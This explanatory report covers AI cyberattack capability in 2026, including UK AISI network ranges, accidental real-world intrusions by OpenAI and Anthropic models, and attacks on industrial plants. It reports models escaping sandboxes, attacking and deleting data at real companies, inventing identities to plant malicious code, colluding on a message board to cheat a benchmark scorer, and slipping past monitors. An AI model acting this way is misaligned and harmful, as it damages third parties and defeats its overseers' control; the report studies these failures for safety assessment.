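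The Last Ones is an easy target in some important ways. AISI planted a weak route through the network for models to find. The network had no active defenders and lacked many common security tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

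AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three of these ranges, all with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June 2026. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

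### Zero Energy

The hardest range AISI has reported on, Zero Energy, models the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and followed many standard defensive practices, including an expert review of the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the designers planted no route through the range, so a model had to find a weakness they had missed. In earlier ranges, a solution was guaranteed to exist, and a model could look for the sort of weakness that a test designer would leave.

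AISI tested three OpenAI models. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault in AISI's equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used these figures, but a typical run took about three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it, and doesn't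 show how long human attackers would need.

Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses about how it might be vulnerable, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Building and repairing tools is where coding skill shows most clearly in network attack, because an attacker who can write software can continue when the standard tools fail. The models' approach also resembles an AI researcher's work. If these habits carry over between the two fields, better research ability would itself make a model a better intruder, apart from any gains from coding.

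The model may still fail sometimes, even though it succeeded in all twelve attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But the contrast with Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, is too large to be chance. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The conditions of the test limit what the result shows about attacks on real companies, and some of them matter more than others:

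- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what members of the public can do with the released models.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold inside.
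- The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. This left fewer ways in, such as employees to deceive, but also less to search through.

The result's main weakness is probably that the models started with a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that they can move through a fairly well-secured network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting points separately in the next version of the range.

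Switching off the safeguards doesn't affect a claim about capability, but it is uncertain how much protection they add in practice. AISI researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safety system, and it reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol did.

AISI considers the results a lower bound on the models' abilities, since the models solved the range. It also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity. One of the criteria for that rating is a new kind of attack on a hardened target, and the runs fit it reasonably well, apart from the foothold.

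### Break-ins outside the simulations

It is normally hard to study whether these abilities work on real networks, because nobody can responsibly send a model to attack a stranger. But in 2026, models attacked strangers' networks by accident several times.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16 it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and that it did not know whose agent it was. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI said that the agent was its own. Models that it was testing on a cyber benchmark had escaped their sandboxed test environment and entered part of Hugging Face's live production systems. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. Hugging Face's chief executive told reporters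 that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 records of what they had done, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Much of the early detail came from the victim, Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's much shorter one.

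OpenAI first said that a combination of models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In a later technical report, it attributed the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The models were running without the safeguards and review systems used with OpenAI's products. The case is directly relevant to the expected gap because the model mainly responsible existed only inside a company, and outsiders learned about it because it had broken into someone else's systems.

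The incidents at Anthropic had a different cause. An outside partner had built capture-the-flag exercises and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, the models were connected to the real internet, and in four incidents they broke into real systems:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.
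- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, got into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to reach a real security company's database.

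AISI had an incident of its own on July 28, while running a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

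In these cases, models broke into the systems of real organisations, which nobody had set up to be breakable, so their success is not limited to networks built for them to break into. Versions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 got into real systems even though Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working exploit in Anthropic's browser test and Opus 4.7 did poorly on ExploitGym. Evidently, an intruder that operates computers competently can often get by without advanced exploits if the target is weak enough. Some of this capability therefore arrived well before the superhuman coder.

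The cases provide much less evidence about how often a model would succeed against a chosen target, because the victims were whoever happened to be within reach and nobody counted the failed attempts. Anthropic reviewed about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four, but few of those transcripts involved a model that was trying to attack anything.

### What the incidents show about alignment

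The same events are also evidence about willingness, which should be assessed separately. All these models were working on cyber exercises, so it is unsurprising that they attacked something. But it is worrying that they kept attacking when there was good reason to think the target was real or out of bounds.

Anthropic at first largely accepted the models' claim that they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it found that their reasoning was biased, because they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless, because they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Mythos 5 was the worst case. When researchers edited its transcript to make the outside world look more obviously real, it acknowledged that harm was more likely but generally attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

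Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. When researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so the incidents are weak evidence that the models have a goal of escaping or gaining power. They more strongly suggest that a capable agent can do serious damage just by pursuing its task too aggressively.

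Anthropic also recreated one such situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30 percent of the time. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so weaker skills cannot explain its lower rate. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

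### Detection and long tasks

Evading detection is the clearest weak point. Besides its tests on real software, Irregular gave Astra short challenges in separate skills. Astra averaged 100 percent in simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for Sol. In evasion, Astra averaged 52 percent and Sol 51, so Astra was hardly any better at staying hidden despite being much better at breaking in. This suggests that coding skill does not improve every part of hacking equally. Perhaps a program can learn less about evasion from its errors, since a defender who has spotted an intruder may not let the intruder know.

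Detection was mixed in the real incidents. Hugging Face caught its intruder, and AISI's security team noticed the data leaving. But Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, even though the model had not tried to conceal anything. An intruder may need little skill at hiding when nobody is monitoring the system. The lack of active defenders in AISI's ranges is therefore a serious omission for predicting attacks on well-run companies, but a smaller one for the many organisations with no security team on watch.

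Developers' monitors can often read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to try.

Reliability over long tasks has improved more than evasion, but it is still uneven. Astra had a perfect score on the short network attacks but scored 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer scenarios, up from 27 percent for Sol.

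Long tasks are much harder because the chances of failure at each step compound. If a model gets past each step of The Last Ones with the same probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³². Mythos Preview's initial success rate of 30 percent corresponds to a *p* of about 96.3 percent. The later version's success rate of 60 percent corresponds to a *p* of about 98.4 percent, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the success rate of the whole attack.

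Real steps vary in difficulty. Under the formula's assumptions, the first version would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22, so its failures probably clustered around a few hard steps late in the attack. Agents can also go back and try another way, so a single mistake matters less than the formula implies. Still, the calculation suggests that small improvements in ordinary competence, such as those from coding practice, can suddenly increase what a model achieves on a network.

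Low reliability is also less of an obstacle when attempts are cheap. Ten runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would total less than $2,000, so an attacker could afford to fail most of the time. On a network with active defenders, however, a failed attempt may set off an alarm and put them on guard against the next one.

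## From software to power grids, factories and other infrastructure

An intruder who takes over an office network gets the company's files, accounts and machines. Hacking skill may also give an AI power over infrastructure, depending on the kind.

Digital infrastructure is software that other software depends on. It includes cloud services, which rent out computers; package registries, from which programmers download ready-made code; and build systems, which turn source code into finished programs. A superhuman coder could work on all of these directly. Power grids, water utilities, factories and other physical infrastructure also use computers, called operational technology. But these computers control equipment such as pumps and furnaces, so an attacker who wants a particular result has to understand the physical process as well as the code.

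### Attacks on digital infrastructure

Cloud services let many customers share the same machines and rely on software settings to keep each customer's work and data separate. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in one such system. One model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. The search cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

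The break-in at Hugging Face also took place entirely through digital infrastructure. OpenAI had isolated its test environment so that the models could only install packages, which an internal server fetched from public registries. But the models found flaws in OpenAI's research environment and combined them to reach the internet. Clark writes in the newsletter *Import AI 466* that the models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on, and took the solutions from the company's production database.

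In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into something that other people will install. Circumstances happened to lead Claude Mythos 5 to do this when it published its malicious package. After seeing cases like that, AISI built a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had supposedly failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated the whole environment by producing the responses to Astra's commands.

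In 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked. It wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects, invented identities to deceive the developers, and sometimes made honest contributions first to win their trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies.

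These figures mainly measure willingness to attack, not how often the attacks would have worked, because no real developer had to be fooled. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected its behaviour. The real Mythos 5 incident is better evidence of ability, since outsiders did install that package. The drop from 60 to 2 is encouraging because a clear instruction prevented nearly all of the attacks, though it would not help against a person who instructed the model to attack.

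### The two stages of an attack on a plant

An industrial control system keeps a physical process running. Sensors measure things like temperature and pressure, small computers called controllers adjust the equipment in response, and human operators watch the results on screens. Many plants also have a safety system that shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous.

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides attacks on industrial control systems into two stages. The first is much like any other intrusion, in which the attacker researches the target, prepares tools, gets in, sets up a way to send commands, then explores the network and collects information. Coding skill helps with nearly all of this. The attacker also needs to learn about the plant, and Assante and Lee warn that companies keep a lot of engineering information on their ordinary office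 networks.

In the second stage, the attacker builds an attack for that particular plant, because engineers design each control system around its own process, and a change that ruins one plant may do nothing at another. The attacker usually develops the attack somewhere else, using stolen data, since experimenting on the live plant would risk discovery. The attacker then tests it on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy, before delivering it. This work can cause a considerable delay between the two stages.

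How much of this work an attacker needs to do depends on the goal. Assante and Lee consider it much easier to disrupt a control system than to manipulate the process in a planned way, and harder still to keep the option of attacking again. An intruder can even cause disruption by accident, because some industrial equipment is so delicate that scanning the network for machines can make its communications fail. An AI agent as reckless as Mythos 5 was could therefore disturb a plant without understanding how it works, but it could not reliably choose the result.

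Assante and Lee also argue that a well-designed control network is easier to defend than an office network, because an intruder has to pass through several layers, each of which gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. Connecting the controllers directly to the internet undermines this advantage and may let an attacker skip the first stage.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

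Stuxnet, malware that reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, is the standard example of both stages. Researchers mostly observed it in 2010, but by the earliest estimates the campaign began around 2006 or 2007. The plant's network reportedly had no outside connection, so the malware probably got in on an engineer's laptop or a USB stick. Some experts suspect that the attackers also gathered information by physical means.

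Early versions of Stuxnet may have been unable to damage anything. According to Assante and Lee, investigators believe that the attackers collected data for years, until they knew the control system at least as well as the people who ran it. They then developed and tested the destructive part, which spread through the plant by updating older copies of the malware and acted only when it found the right equipment. A faster programmer would have shortened only the coding portion of this work.

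Havex, another piece of malware from the same period, collected information from thousands of sites, including industrial ones, over at least three years. This was first-stage work, and as of 2015 nobody had documented any second-stage sabotage that followed from it. That is only weak evidence that sabotage was too difficult, because the attackers may have only wanted to spy. Havex also shows how attackers can reach a physical plant through digital infrastructure. Its operators put infected installers on the websites of companies that make industrial software, and some of those companies' customers then carried the malware past their own defences.

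The first publicly known cyberattack to cause a blackout cut power to roughly 230,000 customers in Ukraine on December 23, 2015. Malware enabled the attack but did not cause the outage, according to the programme of the SANS Institute's *SANS European ICS Security Summit* (2016). The attackers had spent months inside the power companies' networks, and they cut the power by operating the companies' own controls. Staff restored power within hours, largely by going to the substations and working the equipment by hand.

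A second attack, in December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv. The attackers had written malware that could communicate directly with grid equipment, which takes more specialised knowledge. Although this attack was more sophisticated than the first, its blackout was shorter, lasting about an hour. Both blackouts were brief compared with the time spent preparing them. An attack that destroys equipment is worse, because the plant can't run again until someone replaces it.

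The attackers were unusually capable, and three cases are too few to establish what such an attack requires. The cases also predate useful AI. But they suggest that software skill was not the main reason industrial sabotage was slow.

### Who has the knowledge in 2026

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes the same point with more recent cases. The security company Kaspersky listed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and Kaspersky's researchers described many modern attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

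One successful attack hit an Israeli food producer. The intruder destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing its settings, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending commands to an industrial controller is easy, according to Help Net Security, but this intruder also had the rare knowledge of refrigeration needed to tell which commands would do damage.

By comparison, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, failed. A bug made it delete itself before it did anything, and much of its sabotage code was unfinished. The self-deletion was an ordinary bug that a good coding model would probably have found in minutes, so the lack of plant knowledge that Help Net Security blames explains only part of the failure. Because some past attacks on industrial systems failed due to bad programming, the record of failures overstates how hard such attacks would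 be for someone with a good coding model.

The most relevant case involving AI is an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, one of nine government bodies that an unidentified attacker breached between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work, and Claude wrote a 17,000-line program that it revised during the intrusion. The attacker was at first looking for data to steal, and Claude then identified a gateway to the industrial network as a valuable target. When the attacker told Claude to break in, it tried to guess passwords and failed. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw anything behind the gateway.

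Help Net Security seems to overstate the model's role when it concludes that the model supplied exactly the knowledge whose absence had kept such attacks rare. Knowing which machine leads to the plant is useful, but it is knowledge about networks. The intruder at the food producer also knew what would wreck the compressors, and the Monterrey case didn't test whether Claude could have worked out anything similar for a water system. The case does show that a model can lead an attacker to take an interest in industrial equipment when they had none at first.

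CSET's older analysis *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would help advanced attackers fail less often but would not help less sophisticated attackers. That was reasonable for models that an attacker has to build from a plant's own data. A general-purpose model has already learned a good deal of engineering from its training text and will explain it to a beginner. But it lacks the details of how a particular factory has set up its equipment, unless someone gives it the documents or it steals them.

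### Tests on industrial systems

AISI's Cooling Tower range is the closest thing to a public test of whether a model can attack a plant. The Decoder describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 failed soon afterwards. Both got stuck on the office-network steps that come before the control system, so their failures are weak evidence of whether they could have attacked the control system itself. AISI made this point about Mythos Preview at the time.

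AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But the simulated control system did not always stop the model once it got through the office network, which is good evidence that industrial systems are not entirely beyond these models.

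It is much weaker evidence that a model could sabotage a real plant. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower is undefended and starts the attacker inside the network. A simulated plant also responds only in the ways its designers programmed, while real equipment wears out, reacts slowly and has people looking after it. AISI's harder Zero Energy range models an office network, so the two Astra models' success there is no evidence about plant control.

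Other tests cover the software in industrial equipment. Manufacturers often don't publish their devices' source code, so an attacker has to work out what the compiled program does, which is called reverse engineering. On SRE-Bench, a set of 262 such tasks that includes device software, Astra solved 99.2 percent with four tries at each, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark uses privately developed programs, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score, and unfamiliar software is therefore not much of a barrier for the best models.

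An AI agent also did well in a 48-hour industrial security contest in 2025, finishing sixth among more than 1,000 teams. It held first place for a while and had completed 32 of the 34 challenges when its operators paused it after 24 hours. But the contest relied on skills close to programming, such as malware analysis and reverse engineering. A test of process knowledge would have to cover how a change in settings affects the equipment and whether the safety system would catch the change. Anyone who built a good test of this might well hesitate to publish it.

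### A robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic tested its models on hardware in a harmless setting. It asked eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls, and let half of them use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long and got further. The best Claude model of the time could not do the work alone and struggled even to connect to the robot.

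Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*'s second phase, repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

These tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and distance sensor. The humans had struggled to choose among several ways to connect, but Opus 4.7 quickly found a good one, and much of its code worked the first time. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. The company had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills, so this looks like a clear case of general training carrying over to work with hardware.

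However, Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it toward the starting point, but with poor control. To bring a ball back, the robot has to detect when the ball has rolled off course, relate this to the last push, and adjust the next one. People controlling the robot by hand could do this after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that did it, and Ilie and colleagues think current models very likely could too, given more time and better scaffolding.

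The tasks that Opus 4.7 did well were mostly programming tasks involving a connected robot. It had trouble when success depended on how a physical object responded. Industrial processes present the same difficulty, often with delays of minutes or hours instead of a fraction of a second. The robot was also an off-the-shelf product, the model did not have to design any of the low-level control of its legs, and a human had to plug in the laptop and approve the commands. The experiment shows that coding skill can let a model operate hardware that has a good software interface, but running or wrecking a factory would require much more.

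### Knowledge, access and physical presence

Coding skill is more likely to fall short of what an attack requires when the target is physical infrastructure rather than digital. But the obstacles vary in strength, and skill at intrusion removes a few of them.

General engineering knowledge is probably one of the capabilities less closely tied to coding skill, since nobody learns how a compressor fails by writing software. But companies build their AI researchers from general-purpose models, whose training data includes engineering textbooks. An AI trained only on code might lack this knowledge, though it would probably also be a worse researcher. In practice, a superhuman coder will therefore have at least a textbook understanding of most industrial processes.

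Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get. If the company keeps its diagrams and settings on the office network, a skilled intruder can steal them. If the important facts exist only on paper or in the heads of long-serving staff, the attacker needs a person to reveal them. Even complete documents may be out of date, since plants change and staff don't always record the changes.

Coding skill probably helps least with testing. An AI that writes software can run it, see the errors and try again thousands of times. An attacker can't do this to a working plant without breaking something or alerting the operators. A superhuman coder could write a simulation of the plant and practise on that, which might save a lot of time. But the simulation would be only as accurate as the stolen data, and the attacker might discover its errors only during the real attack. An attacker willing to accept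 an unpredictable result could skip testing, so the difficulty of testing protects mostly against precise or repeatable sabotage.

Some control networks are much harder to reach than others. One with no outside connection may require someone to carry a device into the building, as at Natanz. Help Net Security describes a group, which US agencies believe is linked to Iran, that has interfered with American water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The group altered what operators saw on their screens. It needed no exploit because the controllers were exposed to the internet, so better coding skill would have added little to its access.

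Workers who can reach the equipment can limit how long an attack lasts. The Ukrainian power companies recovered quickly because they had people who could drive to a substation. An AI with no robots or human helpers could try to lock operators out of the software, but it could not stop them from using a manual switch. Plants that depend entirely on automatic control, or whose spare parts take months to arrive, are more vulnerable.

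An AI that reached superhuman coding tomorrow could therefore probably disrupt some badly protected plants, but it might need much more time and help to cause lasting damage at a well-protected one. It would not face a similar delay with digital infrastructure, where its coding skills are easiest to apply. An AI doing research inside a company already uses this infrastructure all day, as it works on cloud computers, installs packages and submits code to build systems.

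## Why these abilities tend to rise together

Within a few months in 2026, the best models improved at writing software, exploiting its flaws and moving through networks. Their hacking skill might be a side effect of general improvement, or it might come from direct practice at cyberattacks or from developers' work to make agents persistent and cooperative.

### A side effect or a training target

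Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber skills, which emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible because an attacker has to write unusual code, work out what is happening in memory and keep going through hours of failure, and a model that is poor at any one of these will usually fail. An exploit also takes several steps, and small gains at each step compound, as they do in a long attack on a network. General improvement could therefore turn a model that almost never writes a working exploit into one that often does.

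Only Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, but it also has a reason to call the danger accidental, since a deliberate one would be more embarrassing. The word "explicitly" also matters, because a company's usual coding tasks might well include security exercises, and the company could still truthfully say that it had made no special effort to teach hacking.

Four days after the announcement, Beren Millidge (2026), who also works on training AI models, suggested nearly the opposite in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*. Millidge suspected that Mythos Preview was the first model whose developer had seriously used reinforcement learning to teach it cyberattack and defence. Attacks suit this method very well because there is an enormous amount of free software to practise on, a program can check whether an attack worked, and companies had already built the necessary sandboxes for training coding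 agents. Anthropic had also been testing its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, so it may have had exercises it could easily turn into training tasks.

Millidge's main evidence was that Mythos Preview improved hugely on cyber tests, substantially on software engineering and less in most other areas. Gains from making the model larger and training it on more text should have been more even, so Millidge concluded that the cyber gains came mostly from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text.

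Coding still matters on this account, because reinforcement learning strengthens what succeeds, and a model that fails every attack has no successes to learn from. A model that programs well will occasionally succeed at an easy attack, and training can build on that. Millidge calls this a "cold start". Coding skill alone would then not make a model a hacker, but it would make hacking much easier to train.

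Post-training can produce large gains. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. But this doesn't show that Anthropic's post-training included cyber tasks. The uneven scores are also weaker evidence than they look, since small general gains can compound into a sudden jump in one skill. Millidge had no inside information, described the post as highly speculative, and did not discuss Anthropic's denial.

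Millidge also predicted that the open models of the time could probably match Mythos Preview within a year if developers gave them similar training. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's cyber ranges, open models have caught up about as quickly as Millidge expected. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than the models the prediction was about, so its success doesn't show that similar training would have been enough for those older models.

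### Persistence and coordination

In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Drew Breunig (2026) argues that developers deliberately cultivated the abilities behind the Hugging Face break-in, and complains that news coverage dwelt on the models and hardly mentioned the people who had trained them. An OpenAI job advertisement describes training "persistent, proactive" agents that operate computers and collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 to divide complex tasks among agents working in parallel, and Anthropic promoted Opus 4.6 partly on its ability to do the same.

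These abilities were useful in the break-in. According to a reconstruction by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, an agent with an impossible ExploitGym task began looking for ways to cheat. It found an unauthorised message board where more than a thousand agents from separate tasks were working together to trick the benchmark's scorer. Breunig thinks the message board was the surprising part, since the agents already knew how to divide work and follow each other's instructions.

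Persistence is especially likely to rise with coding skill. Customers don't want a coding agent that stops at the first error, so developers have a strong commercial reason to train a habit that is also useful to an intruder. Claude Opus 4.7 probably missed some successes on ExploitGym because it gave up early. By contrast, OpenAI has described a model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox and looked for ways to act outside it, where earlier models had stopped.

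Breunig and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. The autonomy Anthropic describes is largely the behaviour that Breunig says developers designed, and both attribute the hacking to abilities that developers wanted for other purposes. But a model needs more than persistence to get around a browser's defences, so Breunig's explanation fits long attacks on networks better than it fits writing difficult exploits.

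The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where hacking gains should appear | What should happen if a developer leaves out cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General improvement (Carlini and colleagues) | In all strong models, as coding and reasoning improve | Hacking keeps improving |
| Practice at attacks (Millidge) | Mainly in models whose developers added such practice | Hacking falls well behind coding |
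| Trained persistence and coordination (Breunig) | Mainly in long attacks and attacks by many agents | Long attacks keep improving as long as agents become more persistent |

More than one of these explanations may well be right. For example, a developer could train a persistent coding agent, find that it had become a fairly good hacker, and then make it a much better one with a few weeks of targeted cyber training.

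### A simple factor model

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence tests, offers a way to think about skills that rise together. It treats each score as a mixture of something general and something particular:

score on skill *i* = loading *i* × general ability + a skill-specific part

The loading measures how strongly the skill depends on general ability. Suppose we scale all scores and general ability to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose the skill-specific parts are unrelated to general ability and to each other. Then the share of variation in a skill that general ability accounts for is the skill's loading squared, and the correlation between two skills is the product of their loadings.

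For example, if coding has a loading of 0.9 on general ability and hacking has one of 0.8, their correlation is 0.72. General ability accounts for 64 percent of the differences between models in hacking. A chart of the two skills would show a close relationship, even though coding has no effect on hacking in the formula.

Whether a superhuman coder is also better at hacking therefore depends on how the developer produces it. Raising general ability improves hacking too, but raising only coding-specific skill does not, unless practice at coding itself teaches hacking. In that case, models that are better at coding than their general ability predicts should also be better at hacking than it predicts.

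### What benchmark studies find

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu split the benchmarks' shared variation into three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5 percent of it.

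Another analysis, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), covered 156 models and ten benchmarks. A single factor, general ability, accounted for 75 percent of all the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Squaring 0.76 gives 58 percent, so general ability accounted for more than half of the differences between models on every benchmark.

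The number of factors depends on the method as well as the models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, while Zhu's stricter rule supported only one. Even if there are eight, a general factor can still account for most of the variation in scores.

Zhu also tested how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another. Four of the twelve benchmarks, including the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, imitate paid work. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77 percent of the variation, and a three-factor version explained 81 percent. So the detailed pattern of scores improves the prediction slightly, but the average provides most of the predictive power.

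Unfortunately, none of these figures is about hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the institute's general capabilities index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so its researchers had to add 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. Both indexes use a curved version of the factor model, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

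Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A separate *C* for cyber tasks allows for a model being better or worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest. However, Epoch AI scales its indexes for different fields to rise at the same overall pace, so comparing their long-term trends cannot show whether hacking is improving faster than coding.

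If hacking is like command-line work, general ability might predict around three quarters of the differences in hacking skill between models, though this is only a guess. The remaining quarter could matter a lot. Developers care about the few best models, which are similar in general ability, so differences in specific training may determine which of them are dangerous.

### Why correlation does not settle the cause

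Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, as do models with richer training data. If a developer doubles a model's size and its coding and hacking both improve, the extra size may have caused both improvements. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the average correlation between benchmarks on an older leaderboard of open models was 0.64, and that it fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size.

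Developers seldom publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This fall is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval running from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. But release date alone explained about half of the variation in the factor, so much of what looks like general ability is the difference between newer and older models.

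Comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations between their skills. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. One of the benchmarks covered models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Over such a long period, models will rank in a similar order on almost any two skills. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling at close to the rate for software tasks, but two abilities can also grow at the same rate without either causing the other.

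Developers' choices may also make these abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves every skill. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, but developers work on many skills because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

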